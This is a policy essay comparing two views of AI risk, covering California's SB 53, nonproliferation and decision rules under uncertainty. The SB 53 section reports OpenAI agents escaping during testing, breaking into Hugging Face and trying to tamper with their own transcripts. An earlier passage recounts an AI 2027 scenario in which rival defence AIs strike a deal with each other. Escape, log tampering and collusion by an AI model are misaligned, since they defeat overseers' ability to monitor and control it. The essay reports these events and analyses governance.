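Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to centre on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Much of this work has to happen before a shock, such as the theft of a model's parameters, because the aim is also to make harm less likely when one comes. They divide resilience policies into four groups and describe three as "no regret".

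| Group | Examples | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Broad social resilience | Protecting the free press and equitable labour markets | No regret |
| Foundations for defence and policymaking | Research on AI risks, transparency from developers, technical expertise in government, international cooperation, AI literacy | No regret |
| Direct defences | Early warning systems, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, incident reporting, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers | No regret |
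| Spreading AI and the control of it | Competition, open model releases, wide access to AI for defence, several regulators instead of one | Helps if AI is normal technology, but might make a superintelligence harder to control |

They recommend cautiously pursuing even the conflicting policies for now, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently. That advice suits some of these policies better than others. A government that has created several competing regulators can merge them later. It can also stop future open releases, but being ready to change course offers much less protection in that case because models already published cannot be recalled.

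Policies in the no-regret groups can also carry risks. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to adopt AI because they think the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. The AI Futures Project replies that this reasoning fails if the defenders' own systems are misaligned. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, China and the United States each rely on AI for protection against the other, but the two systems make a deal with each other instead. An analyst who holds the superintelligence view could therefore accept one way of helping defenders adopt AI, such as a narrow tool that looks for flaws in a hospital's software, and reject another, such as letting AI run a country's cyber defences.

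### What both camps signed

The November 2025 joint statement in Asterisk, whose second half covers policy, is better evidence of overlap than either camp's own list because people who expect opposite futures signed it.

The signatories agree that alignment is unsolved and deserves more research. The work they mention includes monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer, studying models' internal mechanisms, and supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check. They expect AI systems to remain misaligned on the current trajectory, often in ways that tests miss, so they want people to treat every system as possibly misaligned and limit its power accordingly. But they disagree about how important alignment is. Narayanan and Kapoor think it helps, and they expect other forms of control to help manage the effects of deployment. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think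 those other controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they consider alignment essential for strong AGI.

Both camps also oppose giving current AI autonomous control over critical systems, such as data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decision-making. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* signatories allow for giving AI important responsibilities one day, after rigorous proof that the systems are aligned or adequately controlled.

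The statement asks frontier developers for more than a published safety plan. Developers should have to disclose their safety measures and explain in detail why they believe their systems are safe to use. Independent auditors should evaluate systems regularly during training and again at the end. The signatories also want stronger whistleblower protections and legal "safe harbors" for independent safety researchers. Governments should build enough expertise to test models, follow the industry, and coordinate defences that people outside AI companies have to put in place. In the PHP emergency, for example, the repairs depended on volunteer maintainers and website owners.

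More surprisingly, the *AI 2027* signatories endorse the spread of AI through the economy. They cite AI's immediate benefits, the chance to learn about its strengths and dangers, and its value to defenders, but say they are not recommending "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible". This endorsement is hard to classify because it describes a general direction. A programme that helped ministries adopt AI would fit it, but would break the rule about critical systems if officials began to leave decisions to the system.

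The signatories all think that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one. Narayanan and Kapoor can agree without expecting an explosion, because secrecy also obstructs ordinary oversight. The signatories want AI companies to quickly share information about capabilities, safety techniques and incidents with the public.

### SB 53 in California

California had enacted part of this agenda two months earlier. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

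*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent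 death or serious injury.

SB 53 fairly clearly helps under both views. If the superintelligence view is right, the summaries about internal use matter most, because the dangerous period may begin before any release. If the general-purpose-technology view is right, the law still produces evidence about which risks are real, with little burden on anyone outside a few companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents producing evidence as the law's main purpose. Acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave society exposed, so SB 53 is meant to provide evidence for better rules later. The legislature can amend it at any time. The benefit is modest under both views, however, because SB 53 gives officials no power to stop a dangerous model and does nothing about how a hospital or bank uses AI.

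Legislators accepted part of that weakness to get the bill passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes they made to meet opponents' concerns. They removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold, which had been $100 million. They also narrowed some types of critical safety incident to cases that actually cause harm. After these changes, two industry groups still opposed the bill and three more wanted further amendments.

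SB 53's narrow definition of an incident mattered within a year. Neither OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July 2026 nor the similar escapes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterwards triggered the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The state said that the OpenAI case did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Three of the four types of critical incident require injury, death or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents came close to this when they tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The law was meant to supply early evidence, but it did not require a report of the clearest case so far,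 and the public learned of the break-in because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original one. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to watch for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal would cover what happened to Hugging Face, but not an escape that threatened something other than confidential data.

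As of early December 2026, California's SB 53 remains in force. By mid-September, Governor Newsom had also signed bills on independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). His office calls these the country's first standards for third-party audits of AI (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). At the end of September, the state attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face incident (California Department of Justice, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*).

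California's first annual reviews under SB 53 are due around 1 January 2027. One must recommend whether to update the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers. It does not have to consider the definition of a critical safety incident, so the gap in that definition that mattered in July could remain.

### Restricting powerful models or spreading them

The two views conflict most over nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Examples include export controls on chips, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open-weight releases. The superintelligence view supports nonproliferation because a government can watch a handful of developers but not thousands. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that it would be appealing, and possibly necessary, if future AI were a superintelligence.

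The main objection to restricting who can develop advanced AI is that nobody could enforce the restrictions. Many organisations already publish their code, data and training methods. States and rich companies can afford to train advanced models, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the price. Criminals ignore licences, and the restrictions would have to become more and more intrusive to keep working.

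The argument that nonproliferation will fail is more convincing for existing capabilities than for new ones. The cost of matching last year's model falls quickly, but someone who fears superintelligence cares most about the next model, which needs chips that few companies can make. Nonproliferation could fail to keep a hacking tool from criminals and still slow a race between frontier developers. If the transition takes decades, a delay of a few months is useful mainly if maintainers use it to fix software.

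Narayanan and Kapoor's second objection is that restrictions concentrate power, because fewer companies would compete and only their researchers would have the deep access needed for safety research. The AI Futures Project calls part of this criticism a strawman. It says almost no safety group wants to ban open-source AI while leaving the large companies alone, and most serious proposals are rules for those companies or treaties between countries. It thinks such measures would reduce both the concentration of power and the danger of misalignment. This answers the complaint about open-source bans, but a licence whose paperwork costs millions would still favour companies that can afford it. The AI Futures Project also expected, in mid-2025, that corporate AI would become dangerous long before open-source AI did. But if open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, an estimate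 cited by Chan and colleagues, exempting open models would postpone the conflict only briefly.

A third objection is that restrictions create single points of failure. When many products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, as computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. One stolen copy of the model, or a failure of its alignment, would also undo the whole strategy. The AI Futures Project responds that a government can act faster when there are fewer actors, just as it would be easier to tighten sanctions on terrorist groups in a world with a few large banks than in one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Both arguments are sound. Having few developers makes it easier to intervene but more damaging when an intervention fails, so a government that restricts the number of developers also needs defences that don't depend on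 the restriction.

Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions draw attention away from those defences. They also argue that a nonproliferation mindset leads companies to build systems with too much power. A developer that doesn't trust its users may train the model to judge their intentions, and the model can judge better if it sees their private data, such as their search history. Trying to limit misuse would then give AI more access and more independence. This is a good argument against some safeguards inside models, but it doesn't apply to chip controls or a limit on the number of developers. The essay calls all of these "nonproliferation", which makes the conflict look larger than it is.

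The table below sorts some of these measures separately. The placements are judgements, and the entry for chips is the most open to dispute.

| Measure | If the superintelligence view is right | If the general-purpose-technology view is right | Can anyone undo it? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting unreleased parameters from theft | Stops others from copying a dangerous system | Protects trade secrets and gives defenders time | Yes | Helps under both |
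| Short testing period before release, with early access for defenders | Gives some warning, though internal use may already have begun | Lets maintainers repair flaws first | Yes | Helps under both |
| Export controls on advanced chips | Slow rival developers | Give up trade for a small gain in safety | The rule, but not a rival's new chip industry | Mild conflict |
| Licence for each powerful model | Lets officials stop a dangerous project | Favours large companies and delays useful products | The law, but not the loss of competitors | Conflict |
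| Ban on open-weight release of frontier models | Prevents permanent spread | Reduces competition, research and access for defenders | Yes, though the lost time is gone | Conflict |
| Open-weight release of frontier models | May put an uncontrollable system beyond recall | Supports competition, research and defence | No | Conflict |

### The exchange over extraordinary intervention

In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson discussed the same conflict in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). He called "AI as Normal Technology" one of the best and wisest pieces he had read about AI, and he agreed that the economic evidence so far fits it. US unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. But he considered AI's risks abnormal. In a passage that Kapoor and Narayanan quote, he wrote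 that treating AI as abnormal "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" against selling products that are too dangerous.

Kapoor and Narayanan replied in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Since Thompson had not defined an extraordinary intervention, they proposed three signs of one. First, the intervention restricts people because of anticipated harm, without evidence that the harm is occurring. Second, it burdens people who are not directly responsible, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. Third, it bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders. The more of these signs a measure shows, the stronger its justification must be. They rate voluntary testing before release as mild and chip export controls as modest. Compulsory approval of each new model would be far more extreme.

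Kapoor and Narayanan also describe the burdens such interventions have imposed. Nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an international inspection agency, military confrontation and decades of diplomacy, even with the advantage of a physical bottleneck in enriched uranium. U.S. officials once treated encryption software as a dangerous export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the historical record is mixed, since Americans accepted more federal surveillance after terrorists began to use dynamite.

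Their alternative is resilience, and cybersecurity is their main example. They note that automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained most because they had better access to their own systems. They also admit that earlier transitions were painful (at one point teenagers could bring down major shopping sites and search engines) and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

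The reply also concedes that although slow adoption explains why AI may take decades to transform the economy, an attacker doesn't have to wait for a company to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against alarm over misuse therefore depends on the balance between attackers and defenders, not on how slowly earlier technologies such as electric motors spread. Thompson can consistently believe that AI will be a normal technology in its effects on jobs but not in its effects on security.

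Kapoor and Narayanan are more persuasive about misuse than about loss of control. When a criminal misuses a model, the developer is one step removed, so it is reasonable to ask why the developer should bear the burden. If a company's own system escapes during a test, the company is directly responsible, so a rule for its internal research would not be an extraordinary intervention in that sense. The demand for evidence of harm is also hard to meet if the first clear harm might be irreversible. Still, they are right to ask supporters of intervention to say in advance where they would stop, for example whether they would also restrict the movement of researchers between countries. Without stated limits, nobody can assess the downsides of intervention, as the sorting procedure requires.

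### How much the no-regret label is worth

A "no-regret" policy may be better than nothing under both views and still be a poor use of limited money and time, which the label makes easy to forget. Money spent on AI literacy is not available for alignment research, and a legislature that spends a session on one bill has less time for others. Both camps support more research on AI risks, but they disagree about which research. Narayanan and Kapoor want more studies of what happens after release, such as how criminals actually use AI, because they think safety research concentrates too heavily on harmful capabilities. The AI Futures Project responds that papers on present-day concerns such as bias and fairness already outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences.

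A no-regret policy can also be far too weak. The AI Futures Project accepts that audits and monitoring are useful early on, when AI is close to human level, because they buy time for better solutions. But it compares relying on them against a superintelligence to relying on ordinary web security against a hostile intelligence agency. On this view, a government that had adopted every no-regret policy might be only slightly safer. A weak law could even do harm if it persuaded legislators that they had dealt with the problem. The response to the Hugging Face break-in suggests otherwise, since SB 53's failure to cover the incident led OpenAI itself to ask for a stronger law.

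Political bargaining can add drawbacks to a policy that has few of its own. In June 2026, two US House members, one from each party, proposed a national AI framework that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. An analyst has to classify such a bill as a whole. A duty to report incidents may be harmless by itself, but it may not be worth having if the same bill overrides a stronger state law.

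Many no-regret policies have not become law. Kapoor and Narayanan noted in their reply to Thompson that the federal government had taken no concrete action on transparency, auditing or safe harbours for researchers, even though both camps wanted it. They blame the way American government works, because resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and each gives someone a chance to block it. Restricting a few companies may need only a presidential order, and it has the moral appeal of placing the burden on those who create the risk. They warn that governments that neglect resilience now may be forced into harsher and less effective measures later.

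The states have done better, with California, New York and Illinois all enacting frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But a policy can have opponents even when experts agree on it. A company that must pay for an audit, for example, may well object. The sorting procedure should therefore record whom each policy burdens, because they are likely to lobby against it.

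### Agreeing for different reasons

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, who research AI policy, argued in 2021 that researchers worried about AI's near-term harms and those worried about its long-term dangers could use this kind of overlap to cooperate on selected policies while keeping their distinct perspectives. They drew on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people settle a particular question without agreeing on the reasons. For example, judges with different theories of free speech can still agree that a newspaper may print a certain story.

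SB 53 had this kind of support, and its supporters did not have to accept each other's reasons. Its backers included labour groups, AI safety organisations and Anthropic. A year later, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, called compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a first step and want California to prepare next for AI that fully automates AI research.

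People who hold either view can support transparency, but they want different information from companies. Those who fear an intelligence explosion need to know how a company uses AI in its own research, while those who expect slow diffusion would rather know who uses the released product and how it fails. A reporting form can include both, but legislators under pressure to shorten it will have to choose which questions to keep.

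These agreements can also break down over time. Both camps oppose giving AI control of critical systems today, but the *AI 2027* signatories might accept it once researchers can prove that a system is safe, while others might want the rule to be permanent. A crisis can divide a coalition sooner. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, members who supported a light law as a first step will want different things from those who supported it as a substitute for stricter rules, just when officials most need clear advice. The coalition can reduce this risk by recording at the start what each member expects the policy to achieve and what would make them withdraw support.

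Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, try to unite people around broad aims instead of particular policies. They argue that humanity needs conditions in which people keep meaningful agency alongside AI, and a global security order stable enough for those conditions to develop. Supporters of both views could accept these aims but would still disagree about whether a company should publish the parameters of its best model, because one side would see the release as protecting human agency and the other as threatening it.

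## Choosing between conflicting policies when the probabilities are disputed

A legislature voting on whether to ban open-weight releases of the most capable models has to pass the bill or reject it, whereas a funder could divide a budget between the two views. A list of policies that both camps support doesn't help with that vote. The legislators also face what *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) calls deep uncertainty, where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how likely the outcomes are, or how much each outcome matters. The two camps disagree about all three.

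Decision theorists have several rules for choosing a policy from a table of harms, including expected value, least worst harm and minimax regret. Analysts who use robust decision making look for the conditions under which each policy fails, then try to improve the policies.

### Three rules and one table

Suppose a government can choose one of three policy packages. "Restrict" means requiring licenses for powerful models and forbidding developers to publish the models' parameters. "Spread" means promoting competition and open releases. The third package contains only no-regret policies, such as incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers. The harms below are illustrative, in arbitrary units, and include lost benefits.

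| Policy (illustrative figures) | Harm if superintelligence comes | Harm if it does not | Worst harm | Regret if it comes | Regret if it does not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 20 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Spread | 90 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| No-regret policies only | 45 | 25 | 45 | 25 | 15 | 25 |

An analyst first removes any dominated option, meaning one that another option at least matches in every case and beats in some. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), decision theorists agree on this step, and the hard part is choosing among the remaining options. All three remain here. Restriction does better than the no-regret package only if superintelligence comes, and spreading AI does better than the package only if it doesn't.

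The expected value rule weights each harm by its probability. If *p* is the probability of superintelligence and *H*(*a*, *s*) is the harm from option *a* in case *s*, then:

Expected harm of *a* = *p* × *H*(*a*, superintelligence) + (1 − *p*) × *H*(*a*, no superintelligence)

This gives an expected harm of 60 − 40*p* for restriction, 10 + 80*p* for spreading AI, and 25 + 20*p* for the no-regret package. Spreading AI has the lowest expected harm if *p* is below 25 percent, restriction does if *p* is above 58 percent, and the no-regret package does in between. An official who can't say whether the probability is 30 or 50 percent can therefore choose the no-regret package without resolving that uncertainty.

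The rule of least worst harm uses no probabilities. It looks only at the worst that could happen under each option:

Choose the *a* with the smallest value of max<sub>*s*</sub> *H*(*a*, *s*)

Decision theorists usually state this rule in terms of benefits and call it maximin. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) traces it to work that Abraham Wald published in 1950. The no-regret package is again the best choice under this rule, because its worst harm, 45, is the smallest of any option.

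Minimax regret compares each option with the best available choice in the same case. Regret is the extra harm that a government suffers because it did not make that choice:

Choose the *a* with the smallest value of max<sub>*s*</sub> [*H*(*a*, *s*) − min<sub>*b*</sub> *H*(*b*, *s*)]

If superintelligence comes, restriction is the best choice, with a harm of 20, so spreading AI has a regret of 90 − 20 = 70. The no-regret package is never the best choice in hindsight, but its largest regret is only 25, so it also ranks first under this rule.

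*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* points out that minimax regret and maximin, which people sometimes confuse, agree only in special cases. If every harm in the superintelligence column were 50% larger, the no-regret package's worst harm would rise to 67.5, and maximin would switch to restriction, whose worst harm is 60. Minimax regret would still favour the no-regret package, whose largest regret would be 37.5, against 50 for restriction.

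### When one view claims far higher stakes

If superintelligence were ten times as harmful under every policy, because it might kill everyone, the harms in that column would become 200 for restriction, 900 for spreading AI and 450 for the no-regret package. The other column would stay the same. All three rules would then favour restriction, provided the probability of superintelligence is above about 12 percent in the case of expected harm. Compared with the no-regret package, restriction would have a lower worst harm (200 rather than 450) and a lower largest regret (still 50, rather than 250).

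The no-regret package came out best in the first comparison because the stakes under the two views were similar. If the superintelligence harms are *k* times those in the table, restriction beats the no-regret package once the odds of superintelligence exceed 1.4/*k*. The threshold is odds of 1.4 to 1, or a probability of 58 percent, when *k* is 1, and a probability of about 0.14 percent when *k* is 1,000. If the stakes under one view are large enough, that view can therefore determine the choice of policy even for people who think it is almost certainly false.

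Decision rules that don't use probabilities still depend on the estimates of harm. The rule of least worst harm switches to restriction once the superintelligence harms are more than a third larger than in the table, and minimax regret switches once they have more than doubled. Neither rule uses the probability of superintelligence, so a sceptic who puts it at one in a million gets the same answer as a believer. The statistician L. J. Savage, on whose work Lempert and colleagues draw, noted that minimax regret can be too sensitive to improbable disasters. He also thought it could be undemocratic when used by a group, because the number of people who hold a view makes no difference and members can manipulate the result by misstating the weight they give to each future.

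Climate economists have the same problem. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) describes Martin Weitzman's proposal to add a term to a standard damage formula so that six degrees of warming would destroy half of economic output. The added term significantly raises the estimated cost of emitting an extra unit of carbon today.

The stakes may still be vast, but the size of the claimed harm needs as much argument as its probability. People who hold the general-purpose-technology view can also claim large harms. Dafoe's list of existential dangers from fairly mundane AI includes a durable totalitarian state, and a government that restricts AI to a few companies it controls might make one more likely. Suppose this danger raises the harm from restriction without superintelligence from 60 to 600, while the superintelligence harms stay at their tenfold level. Restriction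 then beats the no-regret package only if superintelligence is at least 70 percent likely, and the other two rules again select the no-regret package. The choice therefore depends on which disasters people include in the table and how much harm they assign to each.

### Testing policies until they fail

Lempert, Popper and Bankes worked at RAND, an American research organisation, and wanted a method that did not begin with a prediction. Robust decision making starts with a computer model that can produce hundreds or even millions of scenarios, each combining one set of assumptions about the world with one strategy. For each scenario, analysts calculate the strategy's regret:

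Regret of strategy *j* in future *f* = (best performance any strategy achieves in *f*) − (performance of *j* in *f*)

Analysts repeat the regret calculation for several measures of good performance, since the parties may have different values. They then look for a strategy whose regret stays small across most futures and measures. Unlike minimax regret, this approach doesn't base the choice on a single worst case. Analysts also search for futures in which a promising strategy fails, work out what those futures have in common, and redesign the strategy.

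Lempert and colleagues tried this on economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century. One strategy, No Increase, prevented pollution per unit of output from rising after 2010. It looked good over a wide range of growth rates. They then had a computer search for its worst case from 500 random starting points. No Increase failed badly if cutting pollution in poorer countries cost much more than it had in the past, because it enforced the target even while those countries' economies collapsed.

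The researchers therefore designed a Safety Valve strategy, which relaxed the target whenever the cost passed 1 percent of output. It had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 plausible scenarios. In its worst case, pollution grew unchecked and epidemics devastated a population that was unusually sensitive to pollution.

The researchers only then considered probability, asking how likely the 51 failures would have to be before a policymaker should prefer the best alternative, a stricter strategy without the safety valve. Each failure would have to be nearly ten times as likely as any other scenario, which gives the 51 together a probability of almost a fifth. When the researchers added an unforeseen technological advance, the required ratio fell to about five. They left policymakers to judge whether the failures were that likely. They also warned that their model was too simple to guide real policy,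 and that RAND colleagues had stood in for the people the policy would affect.

The same approach can test restriction in the AI table. The harm of 20 assumes that restriction works, but Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody could enforce it. Let *q* be the chance that restrictions hold when superintelligence becomes possible, and suppose that a failed restriction does as much harm as spreading AI would. If superintelligence comes, the expected harm from restriction is then 20*q* + 90(1 − *q*), which is lower than the no-regret package's 45 only if *q* is above 64 percent. Below that, restriction does worse than the no-regret package whether or not superintelligence comes. No degree of belief in superintelligence could then justify restriction, even if all the superintelligence harms were ten times larger.

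A legislator who is unsure about superintelligence might therefore learn more from the dispute over enforcement. A government could also use the test to revise the policy, for example by restricting the training of new systems, where scarce chips make enforcement easier, and leaving existing models alone.

### The dispute over using probabilities

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject using expected value to make AI policy. They made the case at greater length in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a large asteroid by combining physics with observations of thousands of small impacts. Forecasters of human extinction caused by AI have no comparable record and no reliable theory, so they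 can offer only personal judgement.

These judgements vary widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a person with training and a strong record in predicting events such as elections and wars, gave 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 percent or less. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, with money at stake, and few changed their minds.

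Forecasters' track records can't show whose probabilities to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are equally good except that one never gives any event a probability below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that that forecaster was worse. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate the probability of rare disasters throughout a career, and no one could tell from the scores.

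Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the calculation's estimates of harms and benefits. Nobody can measure the benefits that a restriction prevents, and they think nonproliferation might make a catastrophe more likely. People also value outcomes differently. Some consider extinction almost infinitely bad because it would prevent all future lives, which would make preventing it everyone's top priority however improbable it was. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. They instead propose combining their robustness test with value pluralism, the principle that governments should prefer policies that people with very different values can accept.

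They object to governments relying on risk forecasts. A state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and a number that nobody can explain isn't one. They accept that these forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, so a philanthropic funder could use them without contradicting the argument. They also think policymakers can use forecasts of nearer and better-defined events, such as economic effects.

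A common reply is that every choice implies a probability, even when the person choosing declines to give one. In the first table, a legislator who votes for restriction over the no-regret package acts as if the probability of superintelligence were above 58 percent. In the tenfold version, a legislator who rejects restriction acts as if it were below 12 percent.

The reply is right that permissive choices also have a break-even point. But the implied probability depends on the harms in the table, which are as disputed as the probabilities, and it may not match what the legislator believes. A jury that thinks a defendant is 70 percent likely to be guilty should acquit, because the law requires more certainty than that before taking away someone's freedom. A legislature can likewise require more evidence for a restriction than for a permission. Legislators can use the break-even point to see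 what their standard of evidence commits them to, and then defend that standard or change it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative also has a gap. Robustness works well when some option is harmless under both views, but every option in the table does some harm under each. A reader commenting on their essay asks how they can be confident that restrictions would raise the risk if forecasts are so unreliable, and suggests that a good policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high. Value pluralism doesn't settle the matter either. Developers can reasonably reject the belief behind a ban on open releases, but other people can reasonably refuse to accept the danger from a release that nobody can recall.

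Analysts who do use forecasts need the probability of superintelligence for the table, not the probability of extinction, because an extinction forecast already includes guesses about how well governments will respond. Another reader of the essay gave the example of an asteroid that people would certainly deflect. The forecast risk of an impact would be about zero, but people would still need to deflect it.

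Forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive are closer to what the table needs, but they disagree just as much. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, collected them in early 2026:

| Source of the forecast | What it predicts | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Some leaders of frontier developers | Human-level AI | 2026 to 2029 |
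| Prediction markets and models based on computing power | Artificial general intelligence, under various definitions | 2030s |
| Survey of AI researchers | Machines that outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| The same survey | Full automation of human labour | 2116 |

The survey answers date from 2023, when the estimated date for AI outperforming humans at every task was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Different definitions explain some of the spread, and the wording of a question can shift an answer by ten to fifteen years. But Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

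A median date is the year by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a government plans as far as 2047 and treats machines that outperform humans at every task as superintelligence. The researchers' median then implies a 50 percent probability of superintelligence by then, which favours the no-regret package in the first table. A company leader who is confident of superintelligence by 2029 would restrict AI, and someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away would spread AI. With comparable stakes, the forecasts can therefore support any of the three policies. With tenfold stakes, all but the most confident sceptics would restrict AI if they thought restriction would work. A slightly better forecast would not settle the argument in either case.

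### Unequal costs of error

Some people try to avoid the dispute by arguing that one mistake would be much worse than the other. Sarma and colleagues set out both cases. (Language models wrote most of their report's first draft, which the researchers directed, checked and revised.) If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments have not prepared, the results could include hasty, chaotic regulation and dangerous capabilities without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050 and governments began preparing in the 2020s, they will have built expertise and testing capacity somewhat early, but both would be useful anyway.

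However, money and staff devoted to a speculative danger are not available for present problems. Badly designed rules can favour large companies, obstruct open-source developers and weaken defensive tools. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread thinly and arrive late, and nobody can count the inventions people never attempted. The argument from unequal harms also sets no clear limit on spending, since a sufficiently terrible disaster could justify almost any amount on precautions.

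Sarma and colleagues respond by recommending actions that are useful in many futures, such as building government expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems. For security, they would assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability is much worse than building a testing programme too soon. This reasoning is convincing for testing programmes, but it doesn't extend to licences and bans. In the first table, if superintelligence never arrives, a government has a regret of 15 if it adopted the no-regret package and 50 if it restricted AI. The recommendation also doesn't solve the legislators' problem, because they still have to vote on the ban.

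Climate researchers have gone further and measured how much worse it is to emit too much carbon than too little. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) combined parts of published models into 100 different models of climate and the economy. They found the best policy under each model and then tested every policy in all 100. The policy with the smallest maximum regret ended net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. The policy that maximised expected welfare, with every model given equal probability, ended them almost thirty years later. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes more carbon than the best policy caused, on average, four times as much regret as emitting the same amount less.

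Minimax regret can therefore favour strict action over a moderate policy when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, as it did in the tenfold AI table. The climate result depended heavily on models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, an assumption that experts still dispute. Rennels and colleagues could identify that assumption because they had a large set of published models to compare. AI governance has no equivalent set, so for now claims that one mistake would be far worse rest mostly on judgement.

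### Where the table misleads

The AI table's most obvious fault is that it has only two futures. It has no column for a superintelligence that arrives in 2060, for a rival state that builds one while others hold back, or for the many interacting systems of Dafoe's ecology view. Lempert and colleagues call any choice of a few scenarios ultimately arbitrary. They also cite psychological research showing that people are drawn to stories about one dramatic event and neglect slow, cumulative change. This bias would favour the superintelligence column over harms such as growing inequality. More columns help, especially if each camp writes some, but they can't cover everything. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* describes decision theory as the study of "known unknowns", and some important possibilities may not have occurred to anyone.

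Leaving out an option can matter just as much. Suppose a proposal would limit automated AI research inside frontier developers and allow open access to older models. If its harms are 30 with superintelligence and 20 without, it does less harm than the no-regret package in both cases. Even with tenfold stakes, the government would then have to put the probability of superintelligence above 29 percent, instead of 12, for full restriction to have the lowest expected harm. An analyst should therefore try to design a better option before arguing about *p*.

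Another weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the result. In the version with superintelligence harms 50% larger, it favoured the no-regret package. If a total ban on AI research is added, with a harm of 5 if superintelligence would otherwise have come and 200 if not, the ban has by far the largest regret, but it raises the regret of every other policy in the superintelligence case. The no-regret package's largest regret rises to 62.5, and restriction wins with 50. Someone who wants a particular result can therefore influence it by choosing which options to include.

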